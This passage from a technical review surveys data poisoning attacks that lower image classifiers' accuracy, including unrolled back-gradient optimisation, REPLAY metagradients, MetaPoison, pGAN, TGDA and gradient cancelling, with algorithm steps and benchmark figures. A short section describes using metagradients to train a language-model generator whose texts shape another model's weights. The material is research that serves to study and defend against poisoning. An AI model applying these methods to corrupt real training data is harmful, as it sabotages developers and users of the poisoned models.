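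For CIFAR-10, Bouaziz and colleagues gave the attacker access to the weights throughout training and let it craft new poisons at every step. With poisons making up 1% of the data at each step, three of four training runs broke down under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, a common training method that rescales the gradients, the same attack reduced the best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to 66.3%. They described their attack as the first poisoning attack to bring a neural network down to chance level. Given the 8.84% from 2017, that claim holds only if one excludes tests in which a finished network trains on the poison alone.

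Poisoning does much less damage when the attacker prepares the poisons once and the victim trains a new network on all the data. In *Let the Neurons Die*, adding 200 poisons with the same label to 60,000 clean images left most networks at 86–88% accuracy, compared with about 96% without poison. Those figures come from single runs, and one attack with 2,000 poisons spread over all ten labels had almost no effect by the end of training. Lu, Kamath and Yu later judged that existing accuracy-degrading attacks were still "relatively ineffective" against modern architectures. Yang and colleagues did not test either of their methods this way, so their table reports the generator's speed and the harm it does in one update, but does not estimate how its poisons would affect a network trained from scratch.

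## Can the attacker differentiate through the whole of training?

The direct gradient method and the generator both simulate a single weight update, so neither is designed for a victim who trains a new network on all the data. An attacker who knows the training procedure can instead simulate the whole run and differentiate the validation loss with respect to the poison's pixels, through every weight update. This is called *unrolling*. Muñoz-González and colleagues used it against neural networks in 2017, but did real damage only to a very small one. In 2025, a larger version lowered the accuracy of an image classifier trained from scratch by 14 points.

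### Backpropagation through training

Suppose training takes $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ on the clean and poisoned examples together, and write $w_t$ for the weights after $t$ steps. The poison affects every step. To add up its effects, the attacker works backwards from the end. Let $a_t$ be the slope of the final validation loss in the weights at step $t$: it measures how much that loss would rise if someone nudged the weights at that moment and training then carried on as usual. At the end of training, $a_T$ is the ordinary gradient $\nabla_w L(D_{val}, w_T)$. The chain rule gives the rest:

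$$a_t = a_{t+1} - \eta\,H_t\,a_{t+1}, \qquad \nabla_x L(D_{val}, w_T) = -\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} M_t^\top a_{t+1}.$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss and $M_t$ is its mixed second derivative, both evaluated at $w_t$. If training consists of one step on the poison alone, the sum has a single term, which is the attack gradient of the single-update setting.

Unrolling gives the right answer even if training stops early, but the implicit gradient does not. Suppose the toy model trains for 100 steps. Moving the poison by 1 changes each step by 0.0001, and every later step shrinks that change by 1%, so the change made at the first step has fallen to 37% of its size by the end. The hundred contributions add up to the true effect, 0.0063. The sum would approach the implicit formula's 0.01 only if training went on forever.

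Each backward step needs two products of a second-derivative matrix with a vector, and the Hessian-vector shortcut computes both without building either matrix. The backward pass therefore takes time proportional to $T$, as training does.

### Running out of memory

The backward pass needs the weights from every training step, starting with the last. Storing them all can take tens of terabytes. *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) gives the example of a network whose weights take up about a gigabyte and are updated tens of thousands of times.

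They solved this by recomputing the weights, running training in reverse. They wanted to tune settings such as learning rates, but also treated training images as settings. They started with ten blank images, one per digit, and adjusted the pixels until a model trained on those ten did well on 10,000 validation images from MNIST. A poisoner does the same calculation but adjusts the pixels to increase the model's validation error.

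Maclaurin and colleagues reversed gradient descent with momentum, a common variant in which each new gradient adjusts the velocity of the weights. Because the velocity records the last move, they could subtract that move to recover the previous weights, recompute the gradient there, and remove its contribution to recover the previous velocity.

This works with exact arithmetic, but on a computer it "fails utterly". Each training step multiplies the velocity by a number below 1 and rounds off the last digits. The reverse run divides by that number at every step, so the rounding errors grow exponentially. Maclaurin and colleagues fixed this by storing only the digits that rounding would have destroyed. With a factor of 0.9, this takes about 200 times less memory than storing the weights.

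### Back-gradient optimisation, line by line

Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted this method to poisoning, with plain gradient descent in place of momentum. The attacker trains a model for $T$ steps with a fixed learning rate $\eta$, keeps only the final weights $w_T$, and computes the attack gradient as follows:

1. Set a running total $d$, with one entry per input value of the poison, to zero. Set $a$ to the gradient of the validation loss at $w_T$.
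2. Multiply the mixed second derivative at the current weights by $a$, and subtract $\eta$ times the result from $d$. This adds one training step's contribution to the attack gradient.
3. Multiply the Hessian at the current weights by $a$, and subtract $\eta$ times the result from $a$. This carries the slope back one step.
4. Compute the gradient of the training loss at the current weights.
5. Add $\eta$ times that gradient to the weights, to undo the training step.
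6. Return to line 2 until all $T$ steps are undone. The total $d$ is then the attack gradient.

The rest of the loop is the same as in the SVM attack, with $T$ steps of retraining after each move. If there are several poisons, the attacker moves them one at a time and can go through the set more than once.

Line 5 only approximately undoes a step of gradient descent. The original step from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$ used the gradient at $w_{t-1}$, but the attacker is still trying to find that point, so the reverse step uses the gradient at $w_t$. Lines 2 and 3 are also evaluated one step late. Muñoz-González and colleagues listed gradient descent with a fixed step among the procedures that an attacker can trace back exactly, but Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, classed gradient descent without momentum as non-reversible. If the steps are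 small enough, only one earlier point leads to each later one, so exact reversal is possible in principle. It requires solving an equation at every step, which the printed algorithm does not do.

The size of the error depends on the learning rate. Suppose each training step closes 1% of the distance to the minimum. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, the weights return to 99% of their original distance from the minimum, which is close enough. If each step closes half the distance, 20 steps forward and 20 back return the weights to only 0.3% of their original distance. The reversed run then stays near the trained weights, and the attacker evaluates the second derivatives in the wrong places. In a neural network, each step closes a small fraction of the distance in some directions and a large fraction in others.

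Storing the weights at each step would have avoided this problem at the sizes Muñoz-González and colleagues tested. They ran at most 200 steps in the experiments for which they report the number of steps, and even for their convolutional network, 200 copies of the weights fill only about 360 megabytes.

### Spam, ransomware and digits

The first tests used two data sets with two classes each. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, each described by 54 yes-or-no features. The other contains 1,079 programs, about half of them ransomware, each described by 400 such features. The targets were logistic regression, Adaline (an older linear classifier), and a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units. Each model trained on 100 clean examples plus up to 20 poisoned ones. The attacker knew everything about the target and used 400 further examples for validation.

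On Spambase, when poisons made up 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for the two linear models and 25% for the network. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. These results, averaged over ten random splits of the data, are the main support for the paper's conclusion that a small share of poisons can significantly compromise neural networks, but the Spambase network had fewer than 600 weights.

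Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a logistic regression classifier trained on all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 clean training images and 60 training steps. Adding up to 60 poisoned images, just under 6% of the combined set, almost doubled the error. The same number of images with random wrong labels raised it far less. The attack raised the error by a similar amount on every digit, though 5s were somewhat more vulnerable. In an error-specific version meant to get 8s classified as 3s, poisoned images making up less than 4% of the training set raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

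The last target was a convolutional network, the standard type for images. The task was easier (only the digits 1, 5 and 6), and the attacker had a smaller budget of 10 poisons added to 1,000 clean images. Over five splits of the data, the network's error rose slightly but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the poisons raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

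Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, took this as evidence that back-gradient optimisation does not work on deep networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues were more cautious, calling the experiment a proof of concept. They wrote that deep networks "seem to be more resilient" in this simple case and left a systematic test for later. The experiment does not show whether deep networks are hard to poison or this attack was weak. The finished poisons looked identical to the images they started from, so the optimiser may have made little progress, possibly because of the inexact reversal.

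### Do the poisons transfer?

Muñoz-González and colleagues also tried each model as a surrogate for the others. On the spam and ransomware data, poisons made for one linear model did nearly as much harm to the other, and harmed the small neural network less but still noticeably. Poisons made on the network did much less damage to the linear models. An attacker who had to guess the target model would therefore do better to use a linear surrogate, which is also easier to attack.

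That advice fails for the convolutional network. Poisons crafted against logistic regression had no effect on it, and poisons crafted against the convolutional network did no more harm to logistic regression than random label flips. The second result is unsurprising, because a poison that hardly differs from its starting image affects a linear model in much the same way as a label flip.

### A few steps, averaged over many networks

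The attacker differentiates through one training run, but the victim's run will start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. Huang and colleagues found that poisons optimised against a single network fitted its weights too closely and failed to influence new networks, a problem that more exact gradients would not solve.

MetaPoison therefore unrolls only two training steps, but does so from 24 networks at different stages of training. The attacker measures each network's loss after those two steps, averages the 24 losses, differentiates the average, and updates all the poisons. Between updates, every network trains for one more epoch (a pass through the data), and a network that finishes training starts again from new random weights. Crafting 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics card.

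Huang and colleagues gave three reasons for differentiating through only a few training steps. Under mild conditions, the error from leaving out the other steps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps included. Rounding errors grow with every step. A gradient that is exact for one training run also encourages poisons that work only on that run. In their tests, one step was too few, two to nine gave much the same results, and twelve was slightly better. The ensemble mattered more than the number of steps, since poisons crafted on a single network were ineffective.

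MetaPoison was mainly a targeted attack that kept the correct labels and changed the images almost invisibly. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, networks trained from scratch gave the target image the attacker's chosen label in 40–90% of cases. The poisons did not usually change that image's classification within the two training steps the attacker simulated, so their effect must have built up over the full run. When Huang and colleagues tried to raise the overall error instead, it rose by only a few percentage points. They suggested that a loss over a whole set of images constrains the poisons much more than a loss on one image. The correct labels and the limits on how far each image could change must also have limited the damage.

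### REPLAY: training again instead of training backwards

Engstrom and colleagues returned to differentiating through the full training run. They use the term *metagradient* for the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any choice made before training, such as the learning rate. The attack gradient is one example. Their algorithm for computing metagradients, REPLAY, uses the backward pass described above. It saves the state of training at a few points and recovers the others by training forward again, so it doesn't need to store every step or reverse any.

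For example, in a training run with eight states, numbered 0 to 7, the attacker saves state 0, trains to state 4 and saves it, trains to state 6 and saves it, and then trains to state 7. The backward pass can now process states 7 and 6, and the attacker then deletes them. To get state 5, the attacker returns to state 4 and trains for one step. Once the backward pass has processed states 5 and 4, the attacker returns to state 0, trains to state 2, and handles states 0 to 3 in the same way.

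In general, REPLAY splits the run into $k$ segments, splits each of those into $k$ again, and so on. It stores at most about $k\log_k T$ states and takes about as many training steps as $1 + \log_k T$ full runs. For a run of about 1,000 steps, the choice of $k$ has these effects:

| Segments per level, $k$ | States stored at once | Equivalent full training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 |
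| 32 | 64 | 3 |

The attacker has to fix the order of the data and every other random choice within a run so that the replayed steps reproduce the original ones exactly. Because the method replays steps instead of reversing them, it avoids the error that reversal introduces. It works for any optimiser whose steps can be differentiated. Engstrom and colleagues used it on models with up to two billion weights.

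Checkpointing is an old technique that saves some states and recomputes the rest. Maclaurin and colleagues had considered a version of it but rejected it because it needed too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps. Nesting the segments between saved states keeps the memory small.

### Why ordinary training gives useless gradients

A gradient can be exact and still not help with optimisation. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

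The backward recursion shows how this can happen. In a direction where the training loss has curvature $c$, each backward step multiplies the slope by $1 - \eta c$. This factor exceeds 1 in absolute value if $c$ is negative or larger than $2/\eta$. A factor of 1.1 applied 1,000 times gives about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, so the computer records infinity.

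Even a finite gradient may be of little use to the attacker. If small differences grow during training, two runs that begin with almost identical data end with quite different weights. The final loss, plotted against one pixel of the poison, is then a jagged line. The gradient is the correct slope at one point on that line, but the slope is different after the attacker takes a step. Maclaurin and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers for only 50 steps and found that, above a certain learning rate, the gradient no longer indicated the overall direction of the loss. They coped by starting with small learning rates and stopping when the gradient began to grow.

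Engstrom and colleagues instead looked for training routines that respond smoothly to changes in the data, a property they call *metasmoothness*. For a training function $f$, a starting point $z$ (here the pixels of the poisons), a direction $v$ and a small distance $h$, they define it as

$$S = \left|\frac{\Delta(z + hv) - \Delta(z)}{h}\right|, \qquad \Delta(z) = \frac{f(z + hv) - f(z)}{h}.$$

This is the change in slope between one small step and the next, so a low value means a smooth function. Measuring it takes three training runs and no metagradients, so errors in computing metagradients can't affect the result.

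In practice they used a simpler score based on the trained weights. They trained a network on the original images, again after adding a little random noise to 1,000 of them, and a third time after adding twice as much of the same noise. For each weight, they checked whether the second dose of noise moved it in the same direction as the first. A weight that goes from 0.50 to 0.52 to 0.54 counts as $+1$, and one that goes from 0.50 to 0.52 to 0.49 counts as $-1$. The score averages these over all weights, in proportion to the distance between each weight's first and last values. For those two weights it is $(0.04 - 0.01)/0.05 = 0.6$. (This weighting flatters rough training, because a weight that swings out and back to where it began doesn't count at all.)

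Standard routines scored poorly. Engstrom and colleagues improved the score by making the network wider, scaling down its final output, and moving batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network, from after each non-linear function to before it. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with averaging. A tiny change in the data can switch which value is largest, while an average changes gradually. The smoother networks were nearly as accurate as the best ones, but much easier to attack. The higher the score, the more Engstrom and colleagues could raise the validation loss by following metagradients.

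### The CIFAR-10 attack

For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues trained a smoothed ResNet-9, a small modern image network, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of them, a budget of 2.5%, and had 10,000 other images for validation. The attack began with the 1,000 original images unchanged and repeated three steps:

1. Train a new network from random weights, on freshly shuffled data that includes the current poisons.
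2. Use REPLAY to compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch of validation images, with respect to all the poisons at once.
3. Move every value a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, and clip pixels to the range from 0 to 1.

Like MetaPoison's ensemble, using a new network at every round prevents the poisons from fitting one set of starting weights. Unlike back-gradient optimisation, the attack also adjusts the poisons jointly, about three million pixel values at a time.

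Test accuracy fell by about 14 points, from 92.4% to 78%. Engstrom and colleagues compare this with a one-layer network, which reaches 83% on clean data. Gradient cancelling, an attack that Lu and colleagues published in 2023, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues had reported a larger drop, but their poisons could contain pixel values that no real image has, which Engstrom and colleagues did not allow. The small drop under gradient cancelling also suggests that the missing 1,000 clean images explain very little of the 14 points.

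An attacker can smooth a simulation of training but not the victim's own training. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a standard, unsmoothed version of the network on the poisoned data. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 14 for the smoothed network. The smoothed network is therefore a good surrogate for the standard version, but the researchers did not test the poisons on a different type of network.

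The attacker in this experiment is strong. They know the other 39,000 training images and the training procedure, replace examples instead of adding them, and may change an image as much as the pixel range allows. They also optimise the labels, each of which can be any set of ten probabilities, such as 60% cat and 40% ship. A data set that records one class per image could not store such a label, and Engstrom and colleagues do not report how much damage the attack does with single-class labels.

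### Cost and follow-up work

Each round of the attack requires a full training run, the replayed steps, and a backward pass through calculations that already contain a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this last part takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. They also had to use 32-bit arithmetic, and the specialised software that speeds up normal training did not yet support these calculations. The rounds must run one after another because each depends on the poisons from the previous one. This is practical for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, but against a model that takes weeks to train, the attacker would need a smaller surrogate.

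There is some evidence that examples optimised on small networks work on larger ones. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used metagradients to design canaries, training examples that an auditor inserts to test whether a model reveals what it trained on. Canaries designed on a small ResNet worked better than ordinary ones on larger networks, even when the larger networks were trained with a different, privacy-preserving method. However, a canary only has to leave a detectable trace of itself, which is much easier than lowering the model's accuracy on other data.

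*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts what a model would do without certain training examples by using REPLAY to compute every example's influence on a prediction. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly. This supports the claim that metagradients can describe the effect of real retraining, not only of an infinitely small change.

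These attacks suit images better than text because pixels can be changed gradually and words cannot. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a generator, a language model that paraphrases Wikipedia articles. They trained a second model on the paraphrases and computed a metagradient for each one, which measures how much the chosen objective would improve if that paraphrase counted slightly more in training. They used the metagradients as rewards for the generator. Unlike the generator of Yang and colleagues, this one receives a signal that accounts for the effect of training.

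Thrush and colleagues pursued objectives other than lowering accuracy. One was to make the target's weights encode a small picture of the number 67. The training texts produced the picture without errors when the metagradient covered 96 training steps, but not when it covered one or eight. MetaPoison had gained little from differentiating through more than two steps, so the best number of steps seems to depend on the task. The optimiser also mattered, since generators failed when the simulated training used plain stochastic gradient descent and succeeded when it used Adam.

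Both older approaches are still used to poison small models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* differentiates through a fixed number of training steps, and *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* uses the implicit gradient with an approximate inverse Hessian.

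## Do later generators still trade damage for speed?

On MNIST, the 2017 generator saved time but gave up about seven points of accuracy damage. In 2022, Lu and colleagues used a later generator to craft more than a thousand poisons together. On all three of their MNIST models, it did more damage than back-gradient optimisation, the direct attack they compared it with, and was 16 to 29 times faster. The damage was still small, at most 2.8 points, and attacks without a generator have since done more.

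### pGAN: damage against likeness

The 2017 generator gave the attacker no control over how genuine the poisons looked. In 2019 Muñoz-González and colleagues, a partly different team from the one behind back-gradient optimisation, added that control in a system called pGAN. It trains three networks together:

- The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ and a label chosen by the attacker into a poison.
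- The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an example with that label is genuine.
- The classifier $C$ stands in for the target model and trains on a mixture of clean examples and poisons.

Their joint objective is

$$\min_G \max_{D,C}\; \alpha\,V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\,W(C,G),$$

where $V$ is the ordinary objective of a generative adversarial network and $W$ is minus the classifier's training loss. The generator tries to fool the discriminator and also to raise the classifier's loss. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At $\alpha = 1$ only likeness to real data counts, and at $\alpha = 0$ only the classifier's loss does.

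In each round, the discriminator and the classifier take four training steps each and the generator takes one. The generator's step raises the classifier's loss on the poisons themselves. Because each poison is a direct input to the classifier, this step needs only ordinary backpropagation, without a mixed second derivative. It therefore takes little compute, but pGAN ends up maximising the training loss, which poisons can raise without doing any harm, as in the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues.

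The discriminator may reduce this problem by keeping the poisons close to real examples. In a test with two overlapping clouds of points and a logistic regression classifier, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 moved the poisons towards the overlap, where a mislabelled point can shift the boundary while looking ordinary. At $\alpha = 0$ the poisons were far from both clouds. They were very effective against this linear classifier, but an outlier filter could easily have removed them.

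The main experiments used two pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each classifier trained from scratch on 500 examples per class, after an outlier filter had removed suspicious ones. The poisons carried the label "5" or "ankle boot" and replaced genuine examples of that class.

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the MNIST error rose from 2.5% to just over 12% when poisons made up 40% of the training data. The poisons replaced only fives, so 80% of that class (400 of 500 examples) was fake. Higher values of $\alpha$ did less damage. Fashion-MNIST was harder to poison, although its error without an attack was higher, at 4.75%.

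More training data also weakened the attack. As Muñoz-González and colleagues increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 10,000, keeping the share of poisons at 20%, the gap between the clean and the poisoned classifier narrowed.

pGAN did better at causing one particular kind of error. The generator trained against a classifier for 3s and 5s only, and the poisons then went into the training data of a ten-digit classifier with 10,000 examples. With a budget of 4%, the share of 3s that the network read as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error increased only slightly.

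Muñoz-González and colleagues gave no running times for pGAN. They didn't compare it with back-gradient optimisation, which they thought needed too much computation for networks and data sets of this size. pGAN did more damage than a label-flip attack that chose images close to the other class, but they expected unrestricted label flips to do more damage than pGAN if the developer used no filter.

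### Altering every training image

Also in 2019, Feng and colleagues trained an autoencoder to add noise to every training image. A hard limit $\epsilon$ on the change to each pixel keeps the noise faint. Their generator, unlike pGAN, raises the loss on clean images, and its gradient passes through the victim's training step.

The first attempt updated the generator and the simulated victim in alternation, but neither network stabilized. The revised method trains them separately. In each round, a new victim trains on the altered images while the attacker records its weights and the images used at every step. The attacker then goes back through the record. At each recorded point, the victim takes one trial step on the altered images, and the attacker updates the generator's weights to raise the victim's loss on the clean versions of those images. The procedure runs for 500 rounds. A variant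 avoids storing the record by updating a copy of the generator during the victim's training and swapping it in at the end of the round.

| Data set | Limit on pixel change (scale 0 to 1) | Accuracy, clean training | Accuracy, altered training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.32% | 0.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.28% | 28.77% |
| Two ImageNet classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |

(ImageNet is a large collection of photographs. With two classes, guessing would score 50%.)

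The network learns to predict the label from the noise instead of the picture, so it fails on clean test images, which don't contain the noise. When Feng and colleagues gave the poisoned classifiers only the noise made for the test images, the classifiers still predicted the right label for 95% of MNIST, 93% of the ImageNet images and 73% of CIFAR-10.

These figures are not comparable with those of attacks that add a few poisoned examples, because here the attacker replaces every training image with a slightly altered version. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out that existing attacks of this family assume access to every training example.

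The shortcut stops working if even a modest share of the data stays clean. Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a similar attack from 2021, called error-minimising noise, and a ResNet-18, a widely used image network:

| Share of training images altered | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 86.85% |
| 100% | 19.93% |

Altering the first 80% of the images lowers accuracy by 8 points, and altering the last 20% lowers it by another 67. As long as some images are clean, the network has to learn real features to fit them, and those features also work on the test images. When Lu and colleagues used the same kind of noise to make poisoned images and added them to the training set, at a budget of 3%, accuracy fell by only 0.19 points.

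It is unknown whether the 2019 autoencoder gave up any damage for speed. Feng and colleagues reported no running times. They also didn't compare it with other methods, as a reviewer of their NeurIPS submission pointed out.

### An attacker who moves first

In 2022, Lu and colleagues built an attack called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). It treats the bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, with the attacker as the leader and the developer as the follower. The attacker and developer have different objectives, unlike the generator and classifier in pGAN, which compete over the same loss.

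The attacker follows the *total derivative* of the validation loss, which includes the effect of the poisons on the weights. When the attacker sets the poisons pixel by pixel, this derivative is the attack gradient.

TGDA computes it with the implicit formula that the influence-function attack uses, extended by one factor so that it ends in the weights $\theta$ of a generator instead of in pixels:

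$$\nabla_\theta L(D_{val}, w) = -\left(\frac{\partial D_p}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial w\,\partial D_p}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_w L(D_{val}, w).$$

Conjugate gradients again avoid building the inverse Hessian. The new factor, on the left, is backpropagation through the generator, which converts the desired change to each pixel of each poison into an update of $\theta$. Lu and colleagues describe back-gradient optimisation as the version of this attack that looks ahead a fixed number of training steps, and TGDA as its limit as that number goes to infinity.

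The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains the generator as an autoencoder, so that it starts by reproducing training images, and trains a copy of the target on clean data.
2. The generator takes one step along the total derivative, and the target takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data. This alternation runs for 200 epochs.
3. The finished generator outputs the poisons, and a new network trains from scratch on the clean data plus the poisons.

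The generator receives each starting image and its label but changes only the image. The label stays correct, so this is a clean-label attack, and the attacker needs less control than in the 2017 methods.

The target's 20 steps matter because they allow the poisons to be updated against a network that has already trained on them. Without these steps, the damage to the three-layer MNIST network fell from 1.50 points to 0.02. Resetting the target to its clean weights at each update, as the 2017 generator does, reduced the damage by only 14% to 28%, depending on the model.

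### Why a larger budget takes no longer

Back-gradient optimisation adjusts one poison at a time, so twice as many poisons take twice as long. TGDA adjusts only the generator's weights, and the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of poisons.

The toy model that averages its data shows the idea. Suppose there are $k$ poisons, and the generator has a single weight $\theta$ that it adds to each of $k$ starting numbers. Training returns the average of all $n + k$ numbers, so

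$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial \theta} = \frac{k}{n+k}.$$

With 97 clean numbers and 3 poisons, this is 0.03. One derivative covers the combined effect of all three poisons, and the attacker would still need only one derivative for 30 poisons.

Lu and colleagues state that the running time does not grow with the budget. However, adding poisons lengthens each pass through the training data in proportion to the size of the whole set. Raising the budget from 3% to 100% would multiply the number of poisons by 33 but only roughly double the training data.

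The extra poisons add little damage, however. On the convolutional MNIST network, a budget of 3% caused 1.11 points of damage. In a later test by the same researchers, a budget of 10% caused 1.31 points and a budget of 100% caused 4.76. Each poison in the larger sets therefore does much less harm on average, and the attacker still has to get all the poisons into the training data.

### The benchmark

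Earlier attacks were tested with different data, models and training-set sizes, which made their results hard to compare. Lu and colleagues ran several of them against the same models, adding 1,260 poisoned images to 42,000 clean MNIST images, a budget of 3%. They retrained every model from scratch. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed and how many hours it took to craft the poisoned images.

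| Target model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 in 27 h | 2.79 in 1.1 h |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 in 239 h | 1.50 in 15 h |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 in 2,153 h | 1.11 in 75 h |

(The hours leave out pretraining and the final retraining. The accuracies reported for back-gradient on the convolutional network imply a damage of 0.11, not 0.09.)

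Against logistic regression, TGDA mainly saves time, since back-gradient optimisation does almost as much damage. Against the neural networks, TGDA is both faster and more damaging. Back-gradient optimisation took three months of computing time on the convolutional network, about 1.7 hours per poison, and barely affected it. TGDA took the equivalent of three and a half minutes per poison and did twelve times the damage. Even so, its 1,260 poisons took 75 hours to produce and caused only about 111 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images.

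pGAN also did well in this benchmark. It lowered accuracy by 2.52 points on logistic regression, 1.09 on the three-layer network and 0.74 on the convolutional network. It therefore matched back-gradient optimisation on the linear model and clearly beat it on both networks, though it stayed behind TGDA on all three.

On logistic regression, the attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, which maximises the training loss, was faster than TGDA. It did 2.55 points of damage in 0.7 hours, but it left both networks slightly more accurate than before. Its later version, which steers the model towards chosen bad weights, did 2.79 points of damage to logistic regression in 19 hours but no more than 0.22 points to either network.

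An attacker cannot save much time by running TGDA on a simpler model, because the resulting poisons may do little damage to a more complex one. Poisons crafted against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. The attack on the convolutional network was the slowest of the three, but its poisons transferred best. They lowered accuracy by 3.22 points on logistic regression, 1.47 on the three-layer network and 1.11 on the convolutional network itself.

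Back-gradient optimisation was too slow to run on CIFAR-10, so Lu and colleagues used MetaPoison instead, with its usual two unrolled training steps and 24 networks. The poisoning budget was again 3%.

| Target model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | MetaPoison | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 in 35 h | 4.29 in 42 h |
| ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 in 108 h | 5.54 in 162 h |

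(For MetaPoison on the convolutional network, the reported accuracy implies 1.30 points.)

Here TGDA is slower and more harmful than MetaPoison. The difference in hours understates TGDA's hardware use, because Lu and colleagues split the data into eight parts and ran the attack on eight graphics cards in parallel. MetaPoison was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to make a network misclassify single images.

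An attacker using TGDA can also do more damage by accepting a slower attack. Taking 20 generator steps for each training step of the target, instead of one generator step for every 20 training steps, raised the damage to the three-layer network from 1.50 points to 1.71 but took ten times as much computation.

### Must a generator cost damage?

A generator does not have to do less damage than a direct method. TGDA's generator did more damage than back-gradient optimisation on every MNIST model. An attacker who sets every pixel freely could choose any poison the generator can output, and many others, so the best possible direct attack is at least as damaging. But no method finds the best possible poisons in practice, so the result depends on how damaging the poisons are that each method finds in the time available.

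The 2017 generator followed a proxy for the attack gradient, and the proxy could point in the wrong direction. TGDA follows a version of the real gradient, and an experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that its attack works because of this. They kept the game between attacker and target but had the attacker maximise the training loss instead of the validation loss, which measures harm to clean data. The damage fell from 2.79 points to 0.02 on logistic regression, and the accuracy of the two networks rose slightly.

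The proxy gradient is therefore the most likely reason for the loss in 2017, but other differences could also explain it. The 2017 generator made one poison for a single update, while TGDA makes a whole set for retraining. Besides using a generator, TGDA differs from back-gradient optimisation by adjusting the poisons jointly, keeping their labels correct and approximating the derivative differently. A cleaner test would give the 2017 generator the exact attack gradient and change nothing else.

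The generator's design may also matter, since Lu and colleagues suspected that theirs was too limited. Without pretraining, the generator's images no longer resembled digits, and the damage to the three-layer network fell from 1.50 points to 0.57. Likeness to real data helped this attack, whereas in pGAN giving likeness more weight reduced the damage.

Direct methods have since overtaken TGDA on damage. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, dropped the generator and used an attack called gradient cancelling. The attacker first finds a set of bad weights by altering a trained model directly, without any poisons. Training would normally move away from such weights, because the clean data produce a gradient there. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels of the poisons until their gradients cancel it, by minimising

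$$\tfrac12\,\big\lVert g_{clean} + \varepsilon\, g_{poison}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $g_{clean}$ and $g_{poison}$ are the average gradients at the bad weights and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning budget. If the sum reaches zero, the bad weights are a point where training can come to rest. The target weights never change during the attack, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate training or apply an inverse Hessian. Each step needs one product with the mixed second derivative, which takes about as much computation as a gradient.

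| Target model, budget of 3% | TGDA | Gradient cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 2.79 | 22.97 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 1.50 | 6.10 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 1.11 | 9.55 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.54 | 13.73 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.42 | 13.22 |

Part of this lead comes from pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the MNIST poisons to the range of the clean images, the damage fell to 11.28, 3.25 and 5.87 points, still two to five times that of TGDA. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient cancelling did less than one point of damage on CIFAR-10 with realistic pixel values, so the lead may not hold there. Their metagradient attack, which also sets pixels directly, did 14 points of damage.

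Gradient cancelling and the metagradient attack both adjust all their poisons together, as TGDA does. Much of TGDA's speed advantage over back-gradient optimisation therefore probably comes from adjusting the poisons together, which doesn't require a generator.

### Diffusion models and other recent generators

In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues write that generative attacks "substantially reduce computational costs" compared with optimising each poison. This holds for the 2017 generator on CIFAR-10 and for TGDA relative to back-gradient optimisation, but recent attacks with diffusion models use generators for a different purpose, which makes the attacks slower.

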